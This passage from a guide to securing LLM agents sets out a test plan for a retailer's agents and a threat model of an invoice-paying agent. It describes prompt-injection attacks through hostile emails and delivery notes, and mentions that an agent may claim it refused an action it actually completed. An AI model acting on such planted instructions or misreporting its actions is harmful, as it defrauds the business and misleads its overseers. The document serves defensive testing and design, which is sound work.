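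A gateway also can't correct a bad policy. When He and Yu deliberately used a permissive one, a harmful action received valid permission and went through. In Muruaga's test of 609 simulated attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14, the malicious action was the same type as the user's task, such as creating a false calendar entry when the task also involved writing data. In the other four, the policy didn't ban the relevant combination of actions.

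Permissions that are safe separately can also conflict. In an example from He and Yu, a service has three servers and needs two of them. If two agents each have permission to take a different server offline, the gateway could allow both actions and leave only one server running. The service itself has to check how many servers remain.

A failed log server could also stop every agent, because Muruaga's gateway refuses any action it can't record.

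### A test plan

The team now needs evidence that each boundary works. The table gives four tests for the retailer's agents. The team should run these tests with invented customers and a copy of the payment service.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | Put a request for other customers' addresses in an order's delivery note | No address leaves, and the customer still receives a correct answer |
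| Changed connector | Make a copy of the courier's server offer a cancellation tool and a new description of the tracking tool | The harness blocks both until their owner reviews them |
| Stolen token | Use a copy of the agent's token on another machine, then for another customer's order, then after revocation | The order system refuses all three requests |
| Mistaken agent | Make the operations assistant repeat a £100 refund 20 times, with no attacker involved | The payment service stops at the £500 daily cap, and staff can trace the refunds |

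Testers should check the result in the affected system, because an agent may report that it refused an action it actually completed, or the reverse. A full pass also needs a log entry that shows who started the task, what the agent attempted and which control stopped it. If a control blocks the action but leaves no record, the team may not notice the next attempt.

A model's refusal doesn't show that a boundary works, so testers should run each test two ways. In one, they send the hostile text through the model and count how often it attempts the harmful action. In the other, they make the harness issue the harmful call directly, as Muruaga did in his simulation, and check whether the boundary stops it.

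Testing attacks through the model takes many runs because the model's output varies. If no attack succeeds in n independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. The retailer would need about 300 runs without a successful attack to conclude that the rate is below 1 percent, and only for attacks like the ones it tried. A boundary with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same request each time, so testers should try different routes to the effect instead of repeating one.

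Where the retailer uses approvals, the testers should also change a request after someone has approved it, submit the same approval twice at the same time, and cut the connection before the reply arrives. They should also run a set of ordinary tasks, because a control that blocked everything would pass all the attack tests.

The team should decide before testing how each result will affect deployment. If an address leaks or the refunds exceed the cap, the agent should not go live until the team has fixed the boundary and repeated the test. If the model attempts a harmful action and the boundary stops it, the agent can still pass, but the team should look for a way to reduce such attempts.

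### Do tight limits remove the agent's value?

McKerchar argues for strong controls but acknowledges that the agents people want tend to have all three properties in Willison's test, and that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful.

The test results partly support the objection, because agents completed fewer legitimate tasks under both CaMeL and Muruaga's gateway. A company that bought an agent to save time might reasonably object to that.

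One reply is that an agent can often still do most of the work when only its final action is restricted. OpenAI's coding agent can read the code, find the bug, write a fix and test it. The developer has to review and merge the result, but many companies already require this for code that people write.

Companies can also start with narrow limits. OpenAI recommends giving an agent a clearly defined purpose at first, then adding capabilities once the team has evidence that the limits work. McKerchar suggests first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, so that the team can correct it before it interrupts anyone. When an agent needs a new tool, it can draft the tool's definition and submit it for a person to approve. McKerchar would let safe, frequent actions proceed automatically and require human approval only for rare, irreversible ones.

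These replies work less well for open-ended tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose authors propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and consider this a worthwhile trade. A research agent that has to follow leads across unfamiliar websites would lose much of its value if it were limited to a short list of approved destinations, so it may be better to let it browse freely but give it no access to private data and no ability to change anything.

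The objection is weaker for an agent with a known job. The retailer's support agent needs to look up one customer's orders and reply to that customer. Blocking it from emailing strangers or reading 80,000 other records removes almost nothing the retailer wanted it to do.

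## A worked threat model of an invoice-processing agent

The wholesaler and figures in this case are fictional. The wholesaler pays a software company (the supplier) to host an agent that handles small invoices from other companies (the vendors). The agent reads a shared invoice mailbox, looks up each sender in the vendor register, submits the payment and emails the vendor if something is missing. It can also edit vendors' bank details. It can submit up to 30 payments a minute, each for up to $10,000. The supplier holds the agent's access token.

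On a normal day the agent pays about 40 invoices worth $60,000 in total, and on its busiest day last year it paid $85,000. Staff pay invoices above $10,000. All payments come from one US bank account, which also funds payroll and usually holds about $40 million.

### Component table

| Component | Made by | Run by | Version on record | Owner at the wholesaler | Expected effect | Who can change it |
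|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model company | Model company | Product name only | Security lead | Reads invoices, proposes tool calls | Model company, supplier |
| Harness and token store | Supplier | Supplier | None disclosed | Security lead | Runs tool calls, holds the token | Supplier, at any time |
| Mail connector | Supplier | Supplier | Saved tool list | Accounts manager | Reads the invoice mailbox, emails vendors | Supplier, at any time |
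| Vendor register | Software company | Wholesaler | Release number | Head of purchasing | Stores vendors' contacts and bank details | Buyers, administrators, the agent |
| Payment system | Payment company | Payment company | Saved settings | Treasurer | Checks each payment and sends it to the bank | Payment company, treasurer |
| Identity service | Identity company | Identity company | Saved token policy | Security lead | Issues and revokes the agent's tokens | Identity company, administrators |

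The wholesaler has no way to tell when the supplier changes the harness.

### Authority map

| Link | What the receiving side checks | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone to the invoice mailbox | Spam filtering | Starting a task |
| Agent to vendor register | The agent's token | Reading every record, editing any vendor's bank details |
| Agent to payment system | The token, the $10,000 limit, and that the payee is in the register | Paying any registered vendor |
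| Vendor register to payment system | Nothing | Setting the account that receives the money |
| Agent to mail server | The agent's token | Emailing anyone from the accounts address |
| Supplier's staff and software to the token store | The supplier's own rules | Everything the agent can do |

The payment system takes each vendor's account number from the register, which the agent can edit. Even if the agent can pay only registered vendors, it could therefore send money to any account by changing a vendor's account number.

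The wholesaler cannot inspect the supplier's token store, so it should assume that any code in the supplier's service can use any credential the service holds. In *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, Stevens (2026) makes the same assumption about the process of a single operations agent, which reads tickets, queries a database and sends email, until he has examined how the agent's tokens are handled.

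### Data paths

| Source | Who can write to it | Actions it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice emails and attachments | Anyone | Editing bank details, paying, emailing |
| Replies to the agent's emails | Anyone the agent has written to | The same |
| Notes in the vendor register | Buyers, the agent, and anyone whose text the agent copies there | The same |
| The supplier's standing instructions | Supplier | The same |

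In the most dangerous path, text from an email enters the prompt and leads to a change of bank details, then a payment. In another, data from the register enters the prompt and leaves by email, which would give an outsider every vendor's bank details. That leak needs its own attack tree because no money moves.

Stevens points out that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, while the chain between the tools often has no owner. At the wholesaler, the head of purchasing owns the register and the treasurer owns the payment system, but nobody owned the chain between them, so the wholesaler assigns it to the treasurer.

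### Rights and maximum completed effect

The team tries the agent's token directly against test copies of each system.

| Action | Supplier's description | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Reads invoices | Every message in the mailbox |
| Edit bank details | Corrects vendor records | Any vendor, with immediate effect and no alert |
| Submit payments | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 each, 30 a minute, with no daily limit and no invoice number |
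| Send email | Contacts vendors | Any address |

At worst, the agent could empty the bank account. At $300,000 a minute, it could pay out the full $40 million in about two and a quarter hours without needing anyone's approval.

### Attack tree

- **OR: money reaches an attacker's account**
  - **AND: a hostile invoice**
    - An email asks for new bank details, openly or in hidden text
    - The model acts on it
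    - The register accepts the agent's edit
    - The payment system pays the new account
  - **AND: a token stolen from the supplier**
    - OR: the thief obtains the token
      - by breaking into the token store
      - through a supplier employee's account
    - The payment system accepts the token from the thief's machine
    - OR: the thief directs the money
      - by editing a vendor's bank details
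      - by paying a sham vendor that is already in the register
  - **AND: an agent error**
    - A fraudster has registered a sham vendor with a name like a real one
    - OR: the agent pays the sham vendor by mistake
      - by matching a real vendor's invoice to the wrong record
      - by repeating an earlier payment after losing the reply
    - The payment system accepts the payment

The hostile invoice might succeed without a prompt injection, using only a polite note that the vendor has changed banks, which often works on people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, a category that includes this kind of fraud, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The figures show that criminals already profit from false payment requests, but not how many cases involved an agent.

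Blocking hidden instructions would therefore close only part of the branch. The *Security and Privacy Considerations* for AP2, the agent payments protocol that Aviv and colleagues analysed, treats every agent as a potential attacker. The wholesaler likewise assumes that the model will sometimes comply with an attacker's instructions.

An agent error is more likely to cause a duplicate payment to an honest vendor than a payment to a fraudster. The team worded the tree's goal in a way that leaves out these duplicate payments, but the controls should cover them too.

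### Estimated loss

Suppose an analyst notices the payments 12 minutes after the first one, and the treasurer takes another 8 minutes to order a stop. If the agent's authority ends at once, the exposure window is 20 minutes. That allows 600 payments, or $6 million.

A stolen token could keep working after the order. If it lasts another 60 minutes, the thief has 80 minutes in all and can take $24 million. With 5-minute tokens, the thief has at most 25 minutes and can take up to $7.5 million.

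A daily limit of $100,000 enforced by the payment system caps the loss at $100,000. A thief would reach that limit in 20 seconds by making ten payments.

The response time is the weakest of these assumptions, since 12 and 8 minutes are guesses. A speaker on the podcast Dark Perimeter describes a slower response to an alert at two in the morning. The alert waits 11 minutes in a queue, an analyst takes 10 minutes to confirm it and 10 more to gather context, and people are still escalating it at around minute 50. This timeline is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is plausible enough to test. The table changes only the response time.

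| Situation | 20-minute response | 50-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| Authority ends at once | $6 million | $15 million |
| Stolen token works for 60 more minutes | $24 million | $33 million |
| Stolen token works for 5 more minutes | $7.5 million | $16.5 million |
| Payment system enforces a $100,000 daily limit | $100,000 | $100,000 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every payment is for the full $10,000 and that the bank neither stops nor recovers any of them. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, reports that the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts in 2025, or 58 percent. The same rate would reduce a $6 million loss to about $2.5 million. However, the 58 percent covers only the incidents the team handled, so the wholesaler shouldn't count on recovering that much.

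### Are the token lifetimes realistic?

Both lifetimes are available in commercial products, though not always in the same one. Okta fixes access token lifetimes at 60 minutes on its built-in authorisation server and allows 5 minutes to 24 hours on a custom one. Microsoft assigns a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, 75 on average, and doesn't allow lifetimes under 10 minutes. Using Microsoft's average would raise the $24 million estimate to $28.5 million, and using its minimum would raise the $7.5 million estimate to $9 million.

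Some services can refuse a revoked token before it expires, but the wholesaler's payment system probably can't. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this feature covers software accounts only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that the feature depends on a particular entry in the token. Even where it works, Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

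Short-lived access tokens also offer less protection if the supplier holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new ones. Okta's built-in server lets refresh tokens last 90 days, and Microsoft's can last until someone revokes them, as long as they are used at least once every 90 days. A thief who stole the refresh token could keep obtaining 5-minute access tokens, so the $7.5 million estimate holds only if the security lead revokes the refresh token by minute 20.

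### Which control to buy first

The wholesaler should add the daily limit first. The limit reduces the possible loss from a stolen token by $23.9 million, compared with $16.5 million for 5-minute tokens. It also works in the other two branches, where shorter-lived tokens do nothing because the agent is using its own valid token. A faster response could match the limit only if someone stopped the agent within 20 seconds. If the response took 50 minutes instead of 20, the case for the limit would be stronger.

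Payment rules don't guarantee such a limit. Since June 2026, Nacha, which governs the ACH network for US bank transfers, has required every business that sends these payments to have processes for identifying fraudulent ones. Its examples of these processes include controls on changes to vendors' payment details and reviews of payment volume and speed. The rules don't require a business to check payments before processing them, so the wholesaler could comply and still discover the fraud only after the money had gone. The wholesaler has to ask the payment company whether it offers a daily limit that the agent's token cannot change.

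If the payment company doesn't offer a daily limit, the wholesaler can open a separate account for the agent, put $100,000 in it each morning and refuse any overdraft. It should also reduce the agent's rate from 30 payments a minute to one. The agent would still finish a normal day's work in 40 minutes, and a 20-minute incident would cost at most $200,000 even without a daily limit.

The limit has two gaps. If it resets at midnight, a theft that begins at 11.55 p.m. could take $200,000, so the wholesaler should ask for a rolling 24-hour limit. A patient thief could also stay under the limit by taking only the $40,000 a day that normal payments leave unused, or $200,000 over five working days. The wholesaler therefore also needs controls on where the money goes.

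### Boundaries, remaining risks and owners

| Branch | Boundary that cuts it | Remaining risk | Owner of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile invoice | The register refuses bank-detail changes made with the agent's token | A clerk makes the false change instead | Head of purchasing |
| Stolen token | The same refusal, and the payment system requires an approved invoice | The thief reads the mailbox and every vendor's bank details | Security lead |
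| Agent error | The payment system matches the vendor, amount and invoice number, and accepts each approved invoice once | A buyer approves a sham vendor's invoice | Head of purchasing |
| All three | The $100,000 daily limit, which caps the loss but doesn't cut a branch | Up to $100,000 a day until someone notices | Finance director |

Removing the agent's right to edit bank details adds little work because vendors rarely change banks. A clerk makes each change after calling the vendor on a number already on file. Banks give business customers similar advice. Fidelity Bank's *Nacha Fraud Monitoring Phase 2* (2026) calls for strong procedures for changes to account information, and UniBank recommends requiring two people where appropriate. The wholesaler can remove the right the same day, even if the daily limit takes weeks to arrange.

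The approved-invoice rule takes more work. The buyer who received the goods approves the invoice in a purchasing system that the agent can read but not edit. Suppose the buyer approves invoice 883 from vendor 1041 for $4,200. The payment system refuses if the agent tries to pay vendor 1407, whose name is almost the same, or to pay invoice 883 twice. AP2 similarly requires each payment authorisation to refer to a particular checkout, so that a thief can't use it for another purchase. The drawback of the rule is that staff have to handle bills that have no purchase order, such as electricity bills.

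Neither boundary prevents vendors' bank details from leaking by email. The mail server should let the agent send email only to the contact address on file for each vendor, but someone who steals the token could still read the register directly. The security lead has to accept that risk or limit the agent to one vendor's record at a time.

The supplier may offer an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence of its controls. Schneider notes that the standard does not require a kill switch for a compromised agent, or caps between an agent's plan and its execution to limit harm. The wholesaler therefore tests the daily limit itself by submitting eleven payments of $10,000 to the test copy and confirming that the eleventh fails.

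In an incident, the treasurer first suspends the agent's account in the payment system. The agent can then make no payments, even if a stolen token remains valid, so this step would reduce the $24 million estimate to $6 million without shortening token lifetimes. The security lead then revokes the access and refresh tokens and ends the agent's sessions. Unit 42 recommends automating such steps so that they happen together. The wholesaler also needs a supplier contact who answers at night. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential and when the company last actually did so. The wholesaler times the replacement in a drill.

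### Events that reopen the model

- The supplier changes the model, adds a tool or reports a breach.
- Anyone proposes raising the $10,000 payment limit, the payment rate or the daily limit.
- Normal payments exceed $90,000 in a day, which would create pressure to raise the daily limit.
- The payment company adds a faster type of transfer that the bank can't recall.
- The agent gains access to another mailbox, register or bank account.
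- A drill takes longer than 20 minutes from the first payment to the suspension.
- A clerk changes bank details without calling the vendor.

The treasurer reviews the threat model once a year even if none of these events occurs. Nacha already requires an annual review of the fraud-monitoring processes, so the wholesaler can do both reviews together.

### Two mistakes a reviewer should catch

An early draft of the model contained this entry:

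> *Hostile invoice: low risk. The payment system pays only vendors in the register.*

The payment system's check against the vendor register works, but it isn't independent because the agent can edit the register. A hostile invoice could get the agent to change a real vendor's account number, and the payment system would then approve a payment to the fraudster. To avoid treating such a check as independent, the reviewer should ask who can change the data that each check relies on. The threat model's entry for this check will be correct only once the agent is blocked from editing the register.

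The draft also contained this estimate:

> *Stolen token: with 5-minute tokens, the maximum loss is 5 × 30 × $10,000 = $1.5 million.*

The calculation leaves out the 20 minutes before anyone revokes the thief's access. Until then, the thief can use the refresh token to replace each expired access token. The window is therefore 25 minutes and the loss is $7.5 million, five times the draft's figure. Because of the mistake, a finance director willing to risk $1.5 million might have paid for shorter-lived tokens and postponed the daily limit.
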